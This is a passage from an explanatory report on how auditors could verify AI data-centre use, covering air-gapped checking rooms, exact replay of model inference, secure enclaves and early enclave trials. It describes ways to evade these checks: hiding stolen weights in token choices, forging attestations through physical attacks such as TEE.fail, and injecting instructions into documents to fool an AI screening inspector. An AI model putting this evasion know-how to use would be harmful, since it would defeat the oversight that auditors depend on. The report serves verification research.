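All these figures assume that every check recognises a violation when it lands on one. If a check recognises only a fraction $d$ of violations, the formula becomes

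$$P(\text{detect}) = 1-(1-dp)^n$$

With $d$ at 10 percent, 3,000 clean checks limit the violating share to about 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The assumption is reasonable for identifying a model if re-execution is exact, but it is much weaker for judging purpose. Someone planning a fraud could split the work into requests that each look innocent. A state that knew what the screening program missed could design all its forbidden requests to escape detection, and extra checks with the same program would not help. This is the strongest reason to keep old records and screen them again with newer software.

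### Where should the environment stand?

Re-execution requires the model's exact weights, so the environment holds one of the data centre's most valuable secrets even if it checks only a few requests. It also contains programmable machines that the auditor controls. Cankaya accepts practically no leakage to the auditor from this room, because even a few bits could matter. More leakage is acceptable in the rest of the data centre, where the concern is that the audited party might smuggle out the results of hidden work, which would usually take far more data.

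Cankaya's main plan keeps confidential data on site by putting an air-gapped environment inside each audited facility. The environment might fill only three server racks, so the parties could guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre. But a state with 40 audited data centres would have 40 rooms in which the other side's machines handled its secrets. Secrets could leak from any of these rooms, and each would need its own guards and inspections.

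A few shared environments would be easier to guard. Harack and colleagues propose one version, a neutral data centre. But weights and customer records would have to travel there by a method that both parties considered secure. A successful attack on a shared site could also expose several companies' models at once. Cankaya lists the choice between local and shared environments as an open question, along with how to supply power to the room securely.

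Baker and colleagues explain how the parties could divide responsibility at an off-site facility. The auditor would supply, guard and operate the computers, which would give it more confidence in the results. The audited party would control the outer room, where it would block radio signals, monitor the cables, supervise the operators and make sure nobody left with a storage device. Someone might still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that companies already face that risk in their own data centres. On site, the parties would rely more on scanning the chips and disclosing their designs, which is difficult because the chips are so complex.

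Local environments seem more realistic for rival states, because neither is likely to send its most valuable weights to a building it doesn't fully control. A company with an auditor in its own country might reasonably prefer one well-guarded shared site, especially if it has many data centres and needs only occasional checks.

### Testing a single model

An auditor who wants to test one model would not need taps, a manifest or months of stored traffic, because the evaluation produces the evidence inside the room. In the biology case, the environment would check the developer's weights against their earlier hash, run the institute's questions, release the score and wipe its memory.

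Scher and Thiergart identified three main difficulties with this kind of evaluation: testing the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides and making the tests effective. They expected basic versions of the security technology to be available soon, although existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. But they called the mutually trusted computing infrastructure needed to re-run a data centre's past work "a tall order". They also warned that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, so even a secure test of the right model might not measure what the auditor cares about.

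The developer could also game the audit by handing over hashes for ten versions of the model and then bringing the safest one to the test. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes the same trick with benchmark data, where someone registers several commitments and reveals only the best. Its remedy is to tie commitments to an agreed name and restrict repeated attempts under that name. This works only if the registry enforces the restriction and knows who is submitting. For a model, the institute could require the developer to name the product and commit to a single set of weights before the evaluation.

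A one-off evaluation does not show what happens afterwards. The continuous audit could detect a developer that passed the test and then served customers a different model, because re-running real requests with the tested weights would expose the switch. It could detect banned uses of the approved model only when the screening program recognised the purpose.

A government institute and a company could therefore start with single evaluations and add taps if their agreement later covered how the company uses the model. Two rival states that wanted to restrict each other's everyday use of AI would need the continuous audit from the beginning.

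## How can the two sides compute together when neither trusts the other's machines?

The most direct answer would be a chip that both states trust, built to a public design in a factory that both can watch. Cankaya urges researchers to give this idea very low priority. A public design does not show what the factory made, and inspectors could easily miss the chemically altered circuits mentioned earlier. Even when just one state has to trust a chip, securing its supply chain takes years and expensive facilities. Hardened chips of this kind exist, for example in air-defence networks, but a rival has no reason to trust their supply chain. The two states would also have to secure the chips around the processor, such as the signal processor that turns changes in brightness into bits in a device that reads an optical cable.

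Cankaya therefore proposes that a state trust a chip only if it made and assembled the chip at home, no matter how closely it has inspected it. The state should trust software only if it wrote the software or can prove mathematically that it works as intended. Few countries could make a fast AI processor themselves, but many more could make a small, slow chip that does one simple job, so the design uses such chips wherever it can.

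### Three clusters, one verdict

Cankaya recommends that the isolated environment contain at least three small clusters of computers, including one that the audited party trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters come from different supply chains and run different software. When the environment checks the customer's request for a contract summary, every cluster receives the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless all their results match.

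Each side can rely on its own cluster because an output is released only if both clusters produce it. If the audited party used a forbidden model for the contract, it can make its own cluster report a false pass, but the auditor's cluster would have to report the same thing. If the auditor has programmed its cluster to attach a paragraph of the contract to the verdict, the audited party's cluster will produce the verdict without it, so the outputs won't match and the paragraph will stay inside. The auditor could learn at most a little from the failure to match.

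The two sides don't strictly need the third cluster if their own clusters are sound. It is a safeguard in case one isn't, because an audited party that had hacked the auditor's cluster would also have to hack the third party's. It might also help show where a fault lies when one cluster disagrees with the other two. But it adds more machines that can break down and delay an honest check, and another foreign party whose hardware handles the weights and customer data.

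### The parts between the clusters

A cluster could also leak data through the way it sends a message, so the parties have to control the cables. The main parts protect different sides:

| Part | Whom it protects | How the other side can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Whichever side receives the copy | Both sides can examine the glass under a microscope |
| Data diode on the auditor's incoming line | The audited party, because nothing can travel back to the auditor | The auditor can inspect it, and the disclosure lists the hashes that the clusters checked |
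| Gateway on the outgoing line | The audited party, because it removes hidden signals | The auditor's cluster receives a copy of what the gateway sent |

A *splitter* copies a light signal from one fibre into two or more. It contains no logic that anyone could secretly use to cheat. If a proper inspection would destroy the part, Cankaya wants the parties to be able to swap it out at a moment's notice and take it to a laboratory.

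A *data diode* lets information travel in only one direction. It can be built with an optical isolator, a component already used to protect lasers from reflected light. But an isolator works only for a certain wavelength, so Cankaya adds two precautions. The sending device has no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. The audited party also watches the line through splitters on both sides of the diode, so it would see any light going the wrong way.

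The *gateway* deals with signals hidden in the light itself. A malicious transmitter could encode part of the contract in slight shifts of its wavelength or in how long it delays each message. The gateway, which belongs to the audited party, converts the incoming light into electrical bits and sends them on with its own laser, so the wavelength shifts are lost. It can also send messages in batches or at random times, which erases the delays.

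Because the gateway contains the audited party's chips, the auditor can't confirm by inspection that it relays messages faithfully. The gateway might change "violation" to "pass", for example. A splitter therefore sends a copy of the outgoing message back to the auditor's cluster, which compares it with the original.

But the auditor's cluster is inside the air gap, and it can report a changed message only through the gateway that changed it. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open question for the network taps, and the problem looks at least as hard here. A digital signature on the disclosure would let the auditor detect from outside that a message had been changed, and a missing message would be suspicious. However, a signature adds bits that the audited party can't calculate for itself, and these could carry hidden data unless the signing method allows only one valid signature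 for each message.

### A trusted instructor and a fast executor

Re-executing a modern model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for most states to make or fully trust. Cankaya therefore divides each side's cluster in two. The *instructor* is a small, simple computer that its owner trusts. It might use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. It compares bits, reads file headers, manages memory and checks that both sides have signed a program before it runs. The *executor*, made of ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust, does the heavy computation.

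The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a computation but withholds the answer that the audited party claimed, because a sabotaged executor that had this answer could return it without running the model. As a result, the executor can match the claim only by doing the calculation.

A model normally writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can process a finished text much faster, often three to five times as fast according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), so the auditor can save time by having the executor process the finished reply instead of generating it again. But then the executor has to read the reply it is supposed to be checking. The instructor can withhold something else, such as numbers from one of the model's last layers that the audited party recorded during the original run. Matching numbers would show that the declared model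 processed the text but not that it chose those words, so the cluster would also have to repeat the random draw that selects each token.

Withholding the answer doesn't help much with the last step of the audit, when the executor screens the contract request for banned uses. The answer there may be just yes or no, and a sabotaged executor could return "no violation" every time. The instructor could test for this by adding invented records that clearly break the rules. Without such a test, the auditor has to rely on the sabotage not having reached the other clusters.

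### Why AI chips disagree

The whole arrangement assumes that honest machines get the same answer, and AI chips often don't, because the order of addition affects how they round. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and then the same thing happens again, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. With rounding, it is possible that

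$$(a+b)+c \neq a+(b+c)$$

An AI chip breaks each long sum into pieces and adds many of them in parallel. The circuits fix part of the order, and software sets the rest, based partly on the *batch size*, the number of requests the chip is processing together. The contract request might therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy time than at a quiet one. When two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times. The software always picked the most likely token, so there was no deliberate randomness, yet the model produced 80 different replies.

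Differences like this would make a room unusable if it released only results that were identical on every machine. If 2 percent of tokens differed, independently of each other, a 600-token reply would match in full about once in 180,000 attempts.

#### Predicting the rounding

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the variation is predictable. Tests on several types of Nvidia chip, with unmodified software, gave identical results whenever details such as chip type and batch size stayed the same. The audited party would have to record these details. Adding other requests to the batch often changed the results, but the content of those requests never did. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's software library shifted the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 percent. Random differences appeared only in some compressed models,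 where the software let parallel processes add to one total in whatever order they finished.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on text-search systems, supports part of this. It reports that repeated runs gave identical results, while changing the batch size altered them by about one part in ten million at standard precision and one in ten thousand at half precision.

Cankaya's demonstration on a small model, mentioned earlier, used an emulator. This program runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia chip, and it includes a four-gigabyte table of how the hardware calculates exponentials. The model, Qwen3-4B, consists mainly of two alternating kinds of block. For the simpler kind, the emulator matched four types of Nvidia chip exactly. For the more complex kind, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers on a text of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also reports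 validating a full pass through the model. This matters for the three clusters because a rival state could use such an emulator to check the work of an Nvidia data centre on processors it had made itself.

The evidence comes from the researcher who designed the room. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips, and only running models, not training them. It also handles only models that use all their weights for every token, whereas most leading models send each token through a few specialised parts. Cankaya expects that extending it to those models would require no new kinds of arithmetic.

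Emulation is also slow, but random sampling limits the number of processors needed. Cankaya considers a day's check of 3,200 requests, each with about 6,000 tokens of prompt and reply, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three server processors. Emulation would require at least ten times as many, which could fit in a small room. By the same calculation, ten times as many requests at 100,000 tokens each would require thousands of processors, so an auditor who checks many long documents would probably need AI chips as executors.

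#### Removing the differences

The audited party could instead change its software so that the order of addition never varies. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library that fixes the order across different types of chip. RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30 percent, but it slowed running or training a model with about a billion weights by around 60 percent. Few companies would accept that slowdown for all their traffic. Cankaya cites newer software that makes results independent of batch size with less slowdown. Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced throughput by about 20 percent, and DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models.

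This convenience can make hidden work harder to detect. Someone could add a forbidden job to a batch of declared requests and leave it out of the records. If the software's rounding depends on batch size, replaying the declared requests may give slightly different numbers and expose the extra job. If it doesn't, the job leaves no such trace. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that leaves these traces.

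Another option is to calculate in whole numbers, which a computer can add in any order without rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) presents software that produced identical bits on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. When it ran a model that picks out objects in images, the selected area matched the conventional version's in all 65,536 pixels. Its speed was tested only against a slow reference version, so it may not be fast enough for a busy data centre. Using integers does not guarantee identical results either. *Signed but Steerable* reports differences of up to 0.03 with one integer format, because the software rescaled the numbers according to the other inputs in the batch.

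*Verde* settles disagreements between computers that ran the same job. Each computer hashes its progress at intervals. A referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ, asks for more detailed hashes within it, and repeats this until only one operation is in dispute. The referee then recomputes that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues show that this finds the right answer if at least one computer is honest. Rival states have no common referee, but a single operation might be small enough for each side's instructor to recompute.

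### What inexact replay leaves open

If exact replay proves impractical, the auditor could accept small differences and judge whether they look innocent. To choose each token, a model first gives every candidate $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value from which anyone can regenerate them. Karvonen and colleagues have the auditor use the same seed and measure how far the claimed token, $t^*$, falls below the auditor's own winner, $\hat{t}$:

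$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. Harmless rounding occasionally makes it slightly positive, while a different model makes it larger or positive more often.

In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. One subtler form of compression took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and the auditor used different hardware, a simple average of $\delta$ could not reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the three models tested.

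This is good evidence about which model ran, but it still leaves room for hidden messages. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who controls a server and hides the model's weights in ordinary-looking replies. In their tests, about 2 percent of tokens were branching points, where rounding alone could tip the choice. If two tokens are acceptable at each branching point, the attacker can send one bit by choosing between them. The capacity is then

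$$0.02 \times \log_2 2 = 0.02 \text{ bits per token}$$

or 12 bits in a 600-token reply. For the 200,000-chip group described earlier, which answers 17 billion requests a day, this adds up to about 25 gigabytes a day if accomplices can collect every reply.

Rinberg and colleagues also measured a limit that does not depend on this simplified picture. For a model with 30 billion weights, their check left an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the replies' capacity. At that rate, a one-terabyte model that might otherwise leak in about a day would take more than 200 days. The false-alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. The limit also assumes that the checking server is honest and that the attacker has no other way to extract data. Carefully chosen prompts might create extra branching points.

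A 200-fold delay could be enough to stop the theft of a model that will soon be out of date. The delay is less useful when the audited party wants to smuggle out the result of a forbidden job, because that result may be very small. At 12 bits per reply, a ten-kilobyte report would fit into about 7,000 replies. Exact replay would leave no room for hidden data in the replies the auditor checks, which is a good reason to prefer it between rival states.

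### Earlier systems that checked before releasing

Cankaya points to several earlier projects that hold back a computer's output until another computation confirms it. N-Variant Systems runs differently built versions of a program side by side and releases an output only when they agree, so an attacker needs one input that defeats every version. An attack that relies on data being at a particular place in memory, for example, would fail against a version that stores it elsewhere. But N-Variant Systems varies only the software, so a flaw in a processor the versions share could affect them all.

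TrustGuard places a small device called a sentry between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The sentry repeats the computer's arithmetic on its own circuits, checks cryptographically that data from memory is intact, and holds each output until it has verified the steps behind it. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry on an FPGA. The design took 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers small enough for a mathematical proof that it works correctly. TrustGuard shows that a simple device can check a much more complex one. However, it relies on a single sentry that everyone trusts, whereas rival states would each need their own.

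The SAFER PATH project aimed to use physically different processors in case some had been sabotaged, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. Aircraft and railway systems have long compared the results of redundant computers, mostly to catch random faults. Such faults rarely hit two machines in the same way at the same moment, but an attacker would try to make that happen.

### Where the room could fail

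The comparison protects the parties only if the clusters have different weaknesses. Suppose an audited party has a 1 in 100 chance of hacking the auditor's cluster and the same chance of hacking the third party's. If the chances are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hacking both. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clusters share an exploitable flaw, the risk of both being hacked is about 11 times as high.

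Shared flaws are hard to avoid because the clusters have to give identical results, and the easiest way to achieve that is to run the same code. Screening for banned uses is the clearest example. If all three clusters use the same AI model as an inspector, hidden instructions in a customer's document could fool all three into approving a violation. The parties could each write their own screening program, but then they would have to investigate more disagreements in which no one had cheated.

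Both sides also have to install their machines in a building that one of them owns. The design doesn't require anyone to inspect the other side's chips, but inspectors must be sure that every device is the right one and that the cables go where they should. Cankaya leaves open how the installation would work and who supplies the device that first turns the data into light, before the splitter copies it to the clusters.

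The power supply creates a risk whoever provides it. If the audited party does, it could briefly disturb the voltage to try to make the auditor's cluster miscalculate. If the auditor does, the power cable is another route through which the audited party's secrets might leak.

A state could also build a replica of the room and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. Cankaya argues that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt, and that a single failure could expose them. This is reasonable, but no one can test it yet, because the three clusters, splitters, diodes and gateway have never operated together, although the emulator and RepOps already run and TrustGuard has a working sentry.

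Cankaya thinks builders could use off-the-shelf parts for almost everything, except perhaps the instructors, so a first trial could be fairly modest. Two teams could each build a cluster to check a small open model while a third team tried to break in. Even if no attack succeeded, the trial would show how often honest clusters disagree. If they disagreed every day, the parties would soon stop treating a disagreement as a warning.

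## Can a secure enclave take the place of an air gap?

Cankaya's room needs three clusters because neither state will trust a chip it didn't make. If both parties trust the same chip maker, they can use a single machine with a secure enclave. The developer or a cloud company runs that machine, normally in an ordinary data centre with an internet connection. The processor protects the secrets without physical separation, by encrypting the enclave's memory and blocking the operator's software from reading it, so the isolation depends on the chip's security.

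### How one agreed program gets both secrets

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that would suit the biology test, and they built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. It works roughly as follows:

1. Both sides review the program that will run in the enclave. Its code and build instructions are public, so each side can compile it and calculate the hash that the chip should report.
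2. The machine starts the enclave, and the chip hashes the firmware and the program as they load. Engineers call this a *measurement*.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the program has the private key that decrypts it.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key. This is the *attestation*. Each side checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measurement with its own hash.
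5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts its weights so that only the program can unlock them, and the institute does the same with its questions.
6. The program decrypts both, hashes them, runs the test and produces a single result.
7. The chip signs the result together with those hashes, and the program publishes the signed result in a public log.

The attestation in step 4 has to tie the program to its key:

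$$A = \text{Sign}(h_{\text{program}},\ pk)$$

Here $h_{\text{program}}$ is the measurement and $pk$ is the public key. If the chip signed only the measurement, the operator could forward a real attestation with its own key attached, then read everything the two sides sent. The final statement similarly ties the result, $R$, to what went in:

$$A_R = \text{Sign}(h_{\text{program}},\ h_{\text{model}},\ h_{\text{tests}},\ R)$$

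In this protocol, the developer never sees the institute's grading code. A regulator reviews it instead, and the enclave runs it in a *sandbox*, a restricted space where it can't interfere with the rest of the program. The grading code could still secretly encode information about the weights in the result, so the developer also needs a strict limit on what the result can contain.

### What attestation does not show

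Attestation shows that the machine is running the agreed program, but not that the program is harmless. If the reviewers miss a bug that copies test questions into an error message, the chip will still produce a valid attestation.

Attestation also can't show that the inputs are genuine. The developer could load a weaker model than the one it sells and get a valid signed score for it. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the customer service in enclaves too. Before answering a customer, the enclave checks that its weights have the same hash as the audited model's, and the customer receives a signed statement linking the reply to the audit. This would provide evidence from customers' servers, which a one-off evaluation lacks. However, the developer would have to keep serving the model from enclaves, and nothing in the protocol stops it from running a different model elsewhere.

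Another problem arises when the model is too big for the auditor's enclave. The protocol lets the developer compress the model inside an enclave and obtain an attestation that the small version came from the large one. But the compressed version may behave differently, and could fail biology questions that the original would answer.

The operator can also stop a test by switching the machine off, because enclaves don't guarantee that a program will finish. A developer expecting a bad score could cut the power before the result appears, blame a fault and try again. The parties could make this harder by having the enclave log the start of every test before it receives the questions, so an unfinished test would at least be visible.

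### Extending the enclave to an AI chip

Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia's "confidential computing" extends the enclave to them. Nvidia has published few technical details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) works out much of how it operates from intercepted messages between its parts.

The GPU can't provide this protection by itself. The sensitive program starts in a *confidential virtual machine*, an enclave big enough for a whole operating system, on an Intel or AMD processor. When the machine starts, the processor and the GPU set up shared encryption keys. The processor then encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in shared memory that the operator can see. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected part of its own memory, where it does the calculation. Results return the same way.

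The GPU needs its own attestation. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture, and a chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia. The GPU signs a report containing hashes of its firmware and settings, and the program in the virtual machine compares those hashes with reference values from an Nvidia online service.

This encryption takes time. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the delay on Nvidia's B200 chips for the company Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Encryption limited transfers between the processor and each GPU to about 10 gigabytes per second, mainly because only one processor core per GPU did the encrypting. At that speed, loading 100 gigabytes of weights takes about 10 seconds, which hardly matters because it happens once.

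Sending many small commands can cause a larger slowdown. Each time the processor told the GPU to start a calculation, the encrypted command took about 12 microseconds longer than an ordinary one. A simulated language model needed about 181 of these commands for each step of its output, and each step slowed from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Bundling the commands together reduced the slowdown to about 4 percent. This is why Asad and Grunseid found overheads of 1 to 3 percent for well-configured models, but 30 to 40 percent for some poorly configured ones.

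The GPU generation also affects security. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts those links, so it is better suited to models that need several GPUs. But Asad and Grunseid tested only its speed and assumed it was secure.

### Who could break the chain?

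An enclave replaces trust in the other party with trust in several outsiders:

| Who or what | What both sides rely on it for | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Sound chips and secret signing keys | Someone forges an attestation that looks genuine |
| Firmware | Keeping the operator out of protected memory | The operator reads secrets while the agreed program runs |
| Data-centre or cloud operator | Keeping people with tools away from the hardware | Someone attacks the machine physically |
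| Code reviewers | Finding bugs and backdoors | The enclave correctly runs a program that leaks |

An audit on a GPU usually involves two chip makers, Nvidia and either Intel or AMD. The parties have to trust much of Nvidia's part without being able to check it, because most of the firmware and some of the software are closed. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million locations in an H100's control registers from the operator's side. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what each one does.

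They also found that the H100 encrypted the content of some management commands but left their status readable, and that the time taken by large transfers could reveal their size. These leaks are much less serious than exposed weights. But the researchers couldn't judge the security of the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

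The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) found no systematic study of what a language model's memory use might reveal to someone watching an enclave from outside. In April 2026, BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reported that University of Toronto researchers could take over a computer through a flaw in its GPU's memory. The attack works on GDDR6 memory. The H100 uses a different type, so the result doesn't show that its enclave is vulnerable.

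Some designers try to save time by keeping only part of a model in an enclave and disguising the rest with random noise generated in advance. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke such designs in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes, and they report that the attack also works on models with 405 billion weights. An auditor should ask whether the whole model is inside the enclave, since a developer could call either design "enclave-protected".

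### The record of attacks

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves on the main processor, which also weakens the protection of any GPU attached to it.

In December 2024, researchers announced BadRAM, an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reported that the attack needed less than $10 of equipment and allowed an attacker to fake attestations. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker needed physical access to the machine or very high software privileges. AMD rated the problem as medium severity and fixed it with firmware updates. SecurityWeek reported that SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, prevented the tampering, although an attacker could still see some patterns in how a program used memory.

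Three physical attacks followed in 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM broke SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which became public in October, worked on newer servers with DDR5 and affected SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could build the equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out, control of its operating system, both of which the operator of a data centre already has.

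TEE.fail is especially serious for audits because it extracts the key that makes attestations believable. An attacker with that key can sign a false attestation for an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, then ran GPU work outside any enclave while passing the checks. In the biology case, the operator could read every question the institute sent to what looked like a secure enclave.

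Both processor makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations, for the same reason. AMD gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack reported by researchers in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham.

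Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not repair the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Some services have since started checking that a machine is in a known, secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors that they know to be there. These measures make the attack harder but don't remove the weakness. They also mean the auditor again has to rely on where the machine is and who guards it.

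### Good enough for a company, but for a rival state?

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were willing to try enclaves together, and the physical attacks don't make that unreasonable. The parties can put the machine in a cloud company's data centre, where neither has access to the hardware. Anyone who wanted to steal the questions would then have to bribe or break into the cloud company, and would face prosecution if caught. The institute should be much more cautious about an enclave in the developer's own building, because the developer would have the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

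Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about audits between states. They consider secure methods for basic evaluations "nearly solved in theory". But in 2024 they pointed out that Nvidia had not designed its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not undergone enough real-world testing to justify confidence. They expected a replacement to take several years if existing chips turned out to have unfixable flaws. TEE.fail, published a year later, supports their concern.

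Scher and Thiergart also suggest that enclaves are less suitable for deeper tests, such as fine-tuning a model or examining its internals. Each result may determine what to try next, so it is hard to agree on all the code beforehand. They think inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre might be a better choice.

Better protection against physical attacks wouldn't answer Cankaya's objection that a rival government has no reason to trust the chip maker. China, for example, would still have to believe that no American agency had a copy of the key Nvidia uses to certify its chips.

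The parties could reduce their dependence on one maker by repeating the audit on several makers' enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues warn that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of $k$ enclaves has an independent chance $q$ of being broken. If the auditor accepts a result only when all the enclaves agree, a forger has to break every one, but a thief needs only one:

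$$P(\text{forged}) = q^k \qquad P(\text{leaked}) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

If each of three enclaves has a 1 in 20 chance of being compromised, the risk of a forged result falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000, but the risk of a leak rises from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 7. As with Cankaya's clusters, shared flaws would shrink the improvement against forgery. TEE.fail, for example, worked on both Intel and AMD processors.

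### Would a guarded room solve the problem?

An enclave could also run inside a guarded, air-gapped room, much like the jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

Guards from both sides would make the known physical attacks much harder, because an attacker would have to attach equipment to the machine unseen. The guards would also know which machine was in the room, so if they had recorded the identity of its chips, an attestation borrowed from another computer should not fool them.

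But the guarding has to begin before the machine arrives. If the audited party had the machine for a week beforehand, it could extract the signing key and use it months later. The parties could reduce this risk by buying several machines from ordinary suppliers and choosing one at random, as MacArthur and colleagues proposed for warhead detectors. That would make it hard for either side to compromise the chosen machine in advance, but it wouldn't help if the manufacturer had compromised all of them.

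An air gap would also make a hidden backdoor in the chips less useful to a thief. The backdoor could send the weights over the internet from an ordinary data centre, but from an air-gapped room it would have to use the permitted result or some unintended signal, such as radio noise. The air gap does much less to protect the accuracy of the result. A backdoor that changed "violation" to "pass" would need no extra connection, because the false result would leave the room as the official disclosure.

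For that reason, an enclave in a guarded room seems a good choice when both parties trust the chip maker but worry about the operator's staff. Rival states would still need to compare results from separately supplied machines, as in Cankaya's design. Each state could use enclaves inside its own cluster to protect against its own technicians, but it should not accept the other side's attestation in place of this comparison.

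The air gap also complicates attestation. Nvidia's standard check goes online to get reference values and to find out whether the company has revoked a chip's certificate. In a sealed room, the parties would have to bring in signed copies of this information through a one-way link and agree on how old the copies could be. Security updates, such as AMD's firmware fix for BadRAM, would have to come in the same way, and both sides would need to review them and agree on a new measurement before the next audit.

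## What have trials on real AI models shown?

Researchers have run at least four trials of audit-style tests on language models inside enclaves. All four used networked machines, so they provide no direct evidence about air-gapped rooms. The first three used models that anyone can download. Only the latest, on one of Google's Gemini models, involved both a company's secret weights and an evaluator's secret questions.

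| Trial | Model | Hardware | Real secrets inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | None |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama-3.1 | Amazon's enclaves | No secret weights |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Eight Nvidia H200s | No secret weights |
| AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, with Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud | Google's weights and code, and the evaluators' prompts |

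### Rehearsals with public models

The 2024 trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation without showing each other their data. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models. Five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the UK institute's secret questions.

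Each side uploaded a fake version of its data in the same format as the real data. A researcher used the fake data to write the test program, and both organisations reviewed and approved the program without seeing the real data. PySyft, OpenMined's software for this kind of collaboration, then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher who had proposed the test, and shut down.

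With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 percent. People spent the rest writing the job and agreeing to it. The total leaves out a lot of work, because both organisations had already set up their servers and opened their firewalls to each other. Trask and colleagues also listed the time needed for internal approval among the things to assess, but published no figure for it.

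The researcher in the trial could see the model's full architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of an unreleased model.

*Attestable Audits*, the 2025 prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1. Its main contribution was the signed link, described earlier, between an audit result and the model that answers a customer. The prototype showed that the protocol could work, but because Llama's weights are public, it did not show whether a developer would trust the protocol with a valuable model.

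### Looking inside a much larger model

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) looks at how outside auditors could securely examine a model's internals as well as its replies. Tlaie later worked on enclave evaluations at Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Farrell works, using a platform from the company Tinfoil.

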